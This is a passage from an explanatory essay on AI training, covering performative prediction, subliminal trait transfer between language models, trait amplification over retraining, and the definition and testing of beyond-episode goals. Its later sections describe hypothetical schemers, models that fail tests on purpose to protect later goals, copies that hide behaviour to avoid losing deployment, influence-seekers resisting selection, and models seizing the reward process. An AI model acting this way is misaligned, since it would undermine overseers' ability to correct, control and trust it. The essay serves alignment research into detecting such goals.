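With $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$, repeated retraining from $\theta = 0$ moves $\theta$ to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, approaching 0.25. The table compares the models when $X = 1$.

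| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model exaggerates the coin's bias. Its predictions are less accurate than the stable model's, but they make the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A language model would do something similar if it wrote text that made future web pages easier to predict. Ordinary retraining gives no incentive for this, because each round treats the existing data as fixed. Retraining the optimal model lowers $\theta$ to 0.267 after one round, and further rounds move it towards 0.25. The stable model still influences the coin, raising the chance of heads from 70 to 75 per cent.

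Developers could create the incentive by taking several candidate models, measuring each one's loss on the data it produces, and keeping the one with the lowest loss. This outer loop would favour the optimal model over the stable one.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is well behaved and the data doesn't change too much in response to the model. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together. In general, though, a model can be stable without being optimal, or optimal without being stable, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) notes that stable models can be far from optimal. The conditions for convergence include strong convexity, which roughly means that the loss is bowl-shaped. Neural networks don't satisfy this, so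 the theorem doesn't guarantee that language models retrained on their own text will converge.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Outputs can also influence a later model in ways that nobody can detect by reading them. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for cats, and had it produce unrelated data, such as number sequences. They discarded the 23 to 38 per cent of sequences that broke the required format and trained a student model on 10,000 of the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

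The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. It also appeared when the teacher produced code or written reasoning instead of numbers. In these experiments, the teacher and student had to start from the same base model or base models that behaved alike.

One of their theorems helps explain why. If the teacher and student start with the same parameters, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, can't move the student further from the teacher's trait. The parameters that determine the next digit also affect what the model writes about animals, so learning to copy the teacher's digits can also change what the student writes about animals. If the student has a different base model, its parameters don't correspond to the teacher's in this way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes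 a later finding that most of the transfer depends on a few "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits its complexity. In their tests with Qwen2.5-7B, 8.9 per cent of answers mentioned wolves before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figure was 1.0 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. When they replaced the prompt used in training with an empty one, the figure at rank 32 fell to 12.9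 per cent.

This makes it doubtful that number sequences would carry traits through a developer's full training run. It's unclear whether the same doubt applies to the original GPT results, because OpenAI doesn't say how its fine-tuning service works. Other kinds of data may also carry traits more strongly than numbers do. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which traits survived faithful paraphrasing and even passed through text that contradicted them. Related traits can also transfer, as *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found with favourite colours.

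Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether a trait lasts over several generations of models. They fine-tuned a teacher to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the base model on numbers the teacher generated, used that copy's numbers to train the next, and continued for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the fine-tuned teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The copies did so in 55.6 per cent of answers in the first generation and 21.1 per cent in the tenth, while the base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

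These figures probably overstate how well a typical trait would last. The researchers chose two of their three teachers because most of their output passed the filter, and in another chain, where the teacher mostly wrote words instead of numbers, the trait disappeared. However, checking only a model's answers can miss a trait. With an empty system prompt, tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, although their internal activations had shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. When the researchers added a tenth-generation model's shift to the activations of the untrained base model, the base model mentioned owls even with an empty system prompt.

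A grader can also pass a trait to a student through its scores. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train a student on its own outputs, scored by a judge model with a hidden preference. The student acquired the preference, but not when the researchers removed the difference in rewards between judges. They also detected no transfer from judges that had the same preference but were built from other data or on another model. Training does reward the student for outputs the judge favours, but in both of these designs the teacher or judge influences the student without being rewarded for passing on its trait.

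### Can a tendency spread without being rewarded?

Some tendencies might seem able to spread by themselves. Suppose a model tends to urge readers to repost what it writes. More of its text goes online, later models train on that text, and they learn to urge reposting too. On this argument, the tendency is like a gene, which can spread without anyone wanting it to. If this is right, training could favour a tendency because of its effects on later models, even though no gradient rewarded it.

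Copying a predecessor's unfiltered outputs alone should not, on average, make a model show a tendency more often than its predecessor did. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* with seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and superstitious optimism. They trained a model to show a trait, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the trained model's outputs, and repeated the cycle. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points out of 100 higher than the first model's.

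Traits mostly stayed level or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials. In a chat setting, superstitious optimism grew with 24 starting examples but faded almost to nothing with 26. Models whose traits grew tended to become incoherent, and one ended up writing little except lucky emojis. With enough data, a trait could last at least 20 cycles without growing.

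The exception was DPO on a model that kept its parameters from one cycle to the next. Roe and colleagues labelled the latest model's replies as preferred and the original model's as rejected, to represent users who always like the newest version better. Traits then often grew extreme, but they mostly didn't when each cycle restarted from the original model.

A calculation helps to explain the difference. Suppose 20 per cent of the original model's replies are superstitious, compared with 30 per cent of the latest model's. The odds of a superstitious reply are then 0.25 and about 0.43. If $\beta = 1$, superstition is the only difference between replies, and DPO reaches its lowest possible loss, then

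$$\text{new odds} = \text{odds at the start of the cycle} \times \frac{\text{odds in preferred replies}}{\text{odds in rejected replies}}$$

Restarting from the original model gives odds of 0.43, so the rate stays at 30 per cent. Continuing from the latest model gives odds of about 0.73, a rate of 42 per cent, and the next two cycles raise the rate to 68 and then 95 per cent. The trait grows here because the labels reward whatever distinguishes the newest model from the original. Careless preference data can therefore amplify a trait, but in this case the gradients do reward it.

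The reposting example also involves a reward, though a less obvious one. Suppose 2 per cent of a model's posts urge reposting, and people copy these three times as often as the others. They then make up 5.8 per cent of the text that the next model trains on. If each generation reproduces its training text, the share rises to 15.5 per cent and then 35.5 per cent. In the formula for imitating samples, three copies of a post have the same effect as giving it an $r_i$ of 3. People copy the post because of its content, and they do so before the update, so the copying falls inside the incentivized episode for writing the post. That episode lasts until developers collect the text, which may be months or years after the post is written.

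The argument is therefore right that a tendency can spread without any developer choosing to reward it, but wrong that no gradient rewards it. Without extra copies, the tendency can only persist, fade or drift by chance. A rare tendency spreads if its extra copies more than make up for what each generation fails to inherit. For example, if text showing the tendency is copied three times as often as other text, the tendency would still spread if each generation inherited only half of it, since 3 × 0.5 is more than 1. The traits that lasted 20 cycles suggest that inheritance can sometimes be nearly complete, in which case even a small copying advantage would be enough.

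No experiment here tests this on the real web, where human-written text would dilute the effect and many models contribute. According to *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), earlier work found that a single model trained on outputs that people select gradually moves towards what they like most. When several models train on one another's outputs, more selection can make a model fit people's preferences better or worse. Developers can also reduce the copying advantage by removing duplicate pages before training. A post that a thousand people copied word for word then counts only once, though this would do less against a tendency that people reword as they pass it on.

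## What makes a goal reach beyond the episode

A model has a beyond-episode goal if it would act to bring about an outcome that comes after the incentivized episode ends. The model might give up something within the episode to get that outcome, or it might care about the outcome only enough to choose between two actions that do equally well within the episode. An engineer can work out from the training program where the episode ends, but can't work out from it what the model would choose.

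### What the model would trade

To make this exact, let $V(E)$ be the value that the model puts on a course of events $E$ after an action at time $t$. Let $h_{\max}$ be the longest incentivized episode of any action in its training. The model's goals stay within the episode if

$$V(E) = V(E') \text{ whenever } E \text{ and } E' \text{ agree up to time } t + h_{\max}$$

This is the same comparison between courses of events that we use to define the episode, except that here we check whether the model's preferences differ, rather than the training updates.

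Suppose training credits a coding agent for one hour, and the agent can repair a program quickly or carefully. The careful repair will save users 10 hours of work next year. The agent picks whichever repair has the higher value of

$$R + \lambda L$$

where $R$ is the expected reward, $L$ is the number of hours saved next year, and $\lambda$ is the weight the agent gives them. If both repairs earn 0.9, any $\lambda$ above zero makes the agent choose the careful one. If the careful repair earns only 0.8, $\lambda$ has to be above 0.01. An agent with $\lambda = 0.002$ would therefore break the tie but refuse the trade.

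With a baseline of 0.9, giving up 0.1 of reward for a later outcome has an advantage of −0.1, so the update makes that choice less likely. Using later outcomes only to break ties loses no reward, so a weak concern for them can survive training.

Even a weak concern for what happens after the episode could affect how a model behaves. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a model that mostly wants to do well in training but also has a slight interest in long-term power. That interest would rarely outweigh a large immediate reward, but it could lead the model to undermine future training or safety work when it would lose almost no reward by doing so and developers are unlikely to notice.

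The later outcome also has to be the model's reason for acting. If the careful repair earns a higher grade, a model that cares only about its grade will choose it too.

Real models may not have one fixed $\lambda$. Carlsmith suggests that a model's goals could begin as a mix of habits and impulses and become a single aim later, perhaps when the model reflects on what it wants. Until then, it might accept a trade in one kind of task and refuse a similar one in another. Some people have adopted very long-term goals through reflection, but he doubts that this is much evidence about AI, since many people never reflect like this and those who do often still choose short-term goals.

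### Long plans, later effects and goals without a date

A model can plan weeks ahead without having a beyond-episode goal if its episodes last for months. Its actions can also have effects that it doesn't aim at. A bug fix may help users for years even if the agent that wrote it cared only about passing the tests.

Goals without a stated time limit are harder to classify. Carlsmith argues that goals don't come with time limits by default, and that making a model indifferent to everything after a certain point may take extra work. In his example, a model has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. It may learn the goal "solve the problem I've been given", which doesn't imply that the answer stops mattering after five minutes.

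He imagines the model spending its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. Suppose the model has a 60 per cent chance of solving the problem now, and nobody else will try if it fails. The letter gives a 70 per cent chance that somebody eventually solves it. A model that wants the problem solved at any time prefers the letter. If the baseline is 0.6, writing the letter has an advantage of −0.6, so training discourages it.

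A model that wants only to hand in a correct answer on time has no reason to write the letter. Neither does a model that wants to be the one to solve the problem, but it might save its notes in the hope of trying again tomorrow, and then it would also be acting on a beyond-episode goal. If they can't write a letter or save notes, all of these models may simply work on the problem.

A goal can also stay within the episode without mentioning time. Carlsmith gives the example of a model whose goal is to answer honestly, regardless of the consequences. Since the goal doesn't concern consequences at all, it doesn't extend to those after the episode.

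The incentivized episode is a span of calendar time, but a model may also learn to measure time in other units, such as tokens or steps in a simulation. Suppose an assistant learns that it has to finish each task within 100 clicks, which take two minutes in training. If a user later interrupts the work for days at a time, 100 clicks could take three weeks. The assistant would then be working towards an outcome far beyond its longest training episode, while still within its click limit. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if it stays within a calendar-time limit.

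### Six cases

The table applies the definition to six cases. In each one, the episode shown is the longest in the model's training.

| Case | Episode | Beyond-episode goal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent plans a month-long project to get a good final grade | One month | No | The grade arrives at the end of the episode |
| A coding agent's fix helps users for years | One hour | No, if it wanted only to pass the tests | It would not choose a longer-lasting fix for the users' sake |
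| An agent writes documentation because graders like it | One hour | No | It would stop if graders no longer rewarded documentation |
| A mathematics solver still cares about the problem after its time is up | Five minutes | Yes, if the concern can affect its choices | It would write the letter if that gave a better chance of an eventual solution |
| An agent trained by short-term approval pursues long-term profit | Until the approval | Yes | It would give up some approval for enough later profit |
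| An agent scores worse now to protect its later goals | Until the grade | Yes | It gives up reward for something after the grade |

The documentation and bug-fix cases show why the usefulness of an agent's work in later years is poor evidence that the agent has a beyond-episode goal. Future programmers may benefit greatly from the documentation, but the agent would write the same pages even if the developers planned to delete the project the next day. An agent that wrote them for the sake of future programmers would have a beyond-episode goal, though a harmless one.

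The verdict on the fifth case holds only if the agent really wants profit. If it wants only approval, its goal stays within the episode. Offering it an unpopular investment that will pay off in three years could show which it wants. Carlsmith suggests that this kind of training can be seen as deliberate goal misgeneralization, since the developers reward short-term behaviour and hope the model will learn to care about results the reward doesn't measure.

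In the sixth case, an agent might fail a test on purpose because it expects a high score to make developers retrain it. Training discourages this. More often, a schemer scores well to protect its later goals. Its goal is also beyond-episode, even though it gives up no reward, because it would give up reward if that served the goal better.

Redwood Research describes a related model, an influence-seeker, which wants to keep its influence over how the AI behaves. It will accept a lower reward today if that helps it survive selection next week. This goal extends past the gradient updates, but only to the developers' next choice of model, so anyone who counts that choice as part of training would place the goal within the episode. If an influence-seeker wants to keep its influence for decades, its goal is beyond-episode whether or not that choice counts as training.

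### A month and a trillion years

Developers are training models on longer tasks, so it matters whether longer episodes make beyond-episode goals more likely. Carlsmith points out that even a month is very different from a trillion years. No training process can punish a model for ignoring what happens in distant galaxies in the year five trillion, because no update can depend on it. If a model trained on month-long episodes gives up reward for the sake of those galaxies, training will penalize it, just as it would if the episodes lasted five minutes. The basic argument against expecting such goals therefore applies equally to both lengths.

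Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. Besides a distant goal, a schemer may need habits of attention, beliefs about the future and practice in predicting the results of its actions. A model trained on month-long projects will already have more of these. He also suggests, more speculatively, that such a model will think more often about events after the episode, which makes it more likely to develop goals about them.

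He also suspects that a model trained to care about the next month is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one trained to care about the next five minutes, but he can't justify this. "Five minutes" doesn't seem much simpler to learn than "a month", so simplicity doesn't seem to explain the difference.

The comparison with a trillion years shows that training can't directly teach a model to care about the distant future. It is less relevant to scheming, which doesn't need such a distant goal. A model trained on month-long projects might scheme for power it expects to gain in a year, and going from one month to twelve is a much smaller extrapolation.

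There is some evidence that models' abilities extend past the lengths they trained on. MemAgent, for example, could answer questions about documents far longer than those in its training. We can't infer from this whether models' concerns extend in the same way. Carlsmith proposes testing whether they do by training models on episodes of different lengths, before they understand their own training, and then seeing how far ahead they look when trading one benefit for another.

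Longer episodes also make within-episode goals more dangerous, because a model that pursues only the current episode's reward has more time to benefit from seizing control of the reward process. Redwood Research similarly argues that a model that expects a reward after one small piece of work probably can't disempower people before then, but one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode might have time to try.

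### On-episode and beyond-episode reward-seekers

Some AI safety researchers apply the distinction to models that want reward for its own sake. An on-episode reward-seeker wants only the reward that reinforces its current action. A beyond-episode reward-seeker wants reward for a wider self, such as every copy of the model with the same parameters. Copies with this wider goal have a reason to help one another across episodes and to hide behaviour that might stop their deployment, so the researchers consider them essentially schemers.

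A model could start out with the goal of getting reward for all its copies, because people usually write about an AI system under a single name, as if its copies were one individual, and developers often train all the copies to have the same character. Reinforcement learning could later narrow this goal to the model's own reward by penalizing it for giving up reward to help other copies. In confessions training, for example, a model that denies a hack to keep it available for later gets less reward now. The change might be easy, because the two goals differ only in whose reward counts.

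A model could also learn to guard the wider goal. It would behave as an on-episode reward-seeker during training so that the updates left its goal alone. The researchers give these tentative credences for models deployed in the near future, on the assumption that the model is one of the three kinds:

| Kind of reward-seeker | Credence |
|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% |
| Beyond-episode, doesn't guard its goal | 20% |
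| Beyond-episode, guards its goal | 25% |

They favour on-episode reward-seekers mainly because they doubt that near-future models will be good at guarding their goals, and because they think a model's idea of itself is easy to change. They also expect episodes to interact during training.

These numbers are based on judgment, and the last reason depends on how developers assign credit. Published methods use team rewards more often than separate ones. If large developers also use team rewards, training doesn't penalize a model for helping its teammates, so it favours on-episode reward-seekers less than the researchers assume.

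They also describe a model that is short-sighted in calendar time but not bounded by episodes. Suppose a model cares about any reward that its copies receive in the next hour, and its own episode ends in ten minutes. It gives up 0.1 of its own reward to add 0.3 to the reward of a copy that will be graded in half an hour. This is a beyond-episode trade, even though the model cares about nothing after the hour. The model would also have little reason to protect its goal, since most of the effects of losing that goal would come after the hour.

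If the other copy's grade arrives in five minutes instead, the model is still acting for a reward outside its own episode, even though that reward comes before the episode ends. A definition based on time alone misses this case. Redwood Research avoids the problem by defining an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current one, so another copy's separately rewarded work is outside it no matter when the grade arrives. But we can't treat every outcome that doesn't affect the updates as beyond-episode, because an agent that cares about a bug its tests don't cover would then have a beyond-episode goal even if the bug caused trouble within minutes.

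Goals can also be narrower than an episode. Redwood Research describes a model that cares only about the return credited to its current action. This model behaves just like an on-episode reward-seeker if one final reward covers the whole task, but behaves differently if different actions earn different returns, as they can under MONA.

### Why training behaviour can leave the goal open

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend and one whose goal is the grader's approval behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. More training of the same kind can't separate them, because both earn full reward. A schemer could also produce the same behaviour.

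Offering a model a trade can help show whether its goal reaches beyond the episode, but the result is easiest to interpret if the model doesn't yet understand its training. For example, a model that wants gold coins over all time reveals its goal by opening the mine. Once it understands its training, it may refuse the trade because accepting would expose its goal or lead to an update that changes that goal. Carlsmith warns that refusal is then no longer good evidence of a short-term goal.

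A model can also recognise a test of its motives. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that identified a stated grader preference as a trap and followed the developer's preference instead, possibly because it thought the real evaluators wanted that.

### What a test has to vary

To find out why a model behaves well, researchers need to change something that matters under one possible goal but not another. Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They put the claims in training documents because a model that read them in a prompt might disbelieve them or suspect a test.

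The copies then received a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The models came from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

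The difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone, because both sets of documents mention honesty often, which may make any model more likely to keep its promise. The late checkpoint's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers treat this dependence as a property of a model on particular kinds of task, so the result doesn't show that the checkpoint seeks reward on every kind of task.

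The extra training might also have changed more than the models' beliefs. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by researchers involved in the study, acknowledges that they didn't broadly compare the original and retrained models on unrelated tasks.

The experiment also doesn't show why the late checkpoint followed the grader. It might have wanted approval for its own sake, or it might have been protecting a later goal. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers the first explanation more likely for current models but says the results fit both. To tell them apart, it proposes varying whether the model believes graders have power over its ability to achieve its long-term goal.

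The promise task could be adapted for this. The table shows how three kinds of model should behave if they believe the documents.

| What the documents claim | Wants what developers intend | Wants reward for its current action | Wants to protect a later goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards honesty, and the score affects the model's future | Keeps promise | Keeps promise | Keeps promise |
| Grader rewards finishing, and the score affects the model's future | Keeps promise | Breaks promise | Breaks promise |
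| Grader rewards finishing, but developers will delete the model tonight whatever its score | Keeps promise | Breaks promise | Has less reason to break it |

The documents in the last row would have to state clearly that the program will still score the action and use that score in an update. Otherwise, a model that wants only its current reward might also stop following the grader. A schemer might still have a reason to please the grader if it thinks other models could carry out its goal.

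Researchers could test how far ahead a goal reaches by keeping the current reward fixed and changing when another benefit arrives. If the episode lasts an hour, the benefit could arrive after 50 minutes, 70 minutes or a week. If the model gives up some current reward for the benefit at 50 minutes but not at 70, its goal may end with the episode. If it gives up as much for the benefit after a week, its goal reaches further. The model's estimate of the episode's length may be wrong, so researchers would also need to find out what that estimate is.

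Redwood Research discusses another kind of trade, called an honest test. Developers truthfully offer a model control of its parameters and training process inside a sealed environment, where it can set its reward to the maximum. The model probably understands that doing this could stop its deployment. A model that wants only its current reward should accept anyway, while an influence-seeker should refuse.

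The test works only if the model believes the offer. If developers repeatedly train against models that accept, they may teach later models that such offers are traps. Refusal is also less informative than acceptance, because an honest model with no interest in reward might refuse too.

### Mistakes about the span

We can measure a goal perfectly and still be wrong about whether it reaches beyond the episode, because that also depends on where the episode ends. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that all future training should include an analysis of the time horizons it rewards.

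| | Reusable script | Month-long project |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Gives up 0.1 on one task to gain 0.3 on the next | Accepts a lower grade in the first week for a better result in the fourth |
| What developers believe | Each task has a separate reward | The final result determines the reward for the whole month |
| What the program does | Adds the two tasks' rewards together | Credits each week's work only with that week's grade |
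| Developers' verdict | Beyond-episode | Within the episode |
| Correct verdict | Within the episode | Beyond-episode |

If developers underestimate the episode's length, as with the script, they may mistake a habit that their own program rewards for a sign of scheming. They could penalize the habit in a separate round of training, but the original program would keep reinforcing it.

When an agent works on a month-long project but is graded weekly, mistaking the whole month for the episode leads evaluators to miss a beyond-episode goal. Accepting a lower grade this week for better results later looks like good project management, but weekly grading discourages it. If the agent keeps making this trade after long training, that is stronger evidence of a persistent goal than the same behaviour would be under a single monthly reward, where the agent might simply have learned to do what training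 rewarded.

A mistake about a small part of training can also change how the whole model is classified, because $h_{\max}$ depends on the longest episode. Suppose developers train a model almost entirely on one-hour tasks but overlook a few jobs in the training whose rewards arrive after three weeks. They would then classify a two-week goal as beyond-episode, although some of the training directly credited actions for results that far ahead. Even if those jobs had too little effect to teach the model anything, the goal would still count as within-episode, but something else would have to explain its origin.
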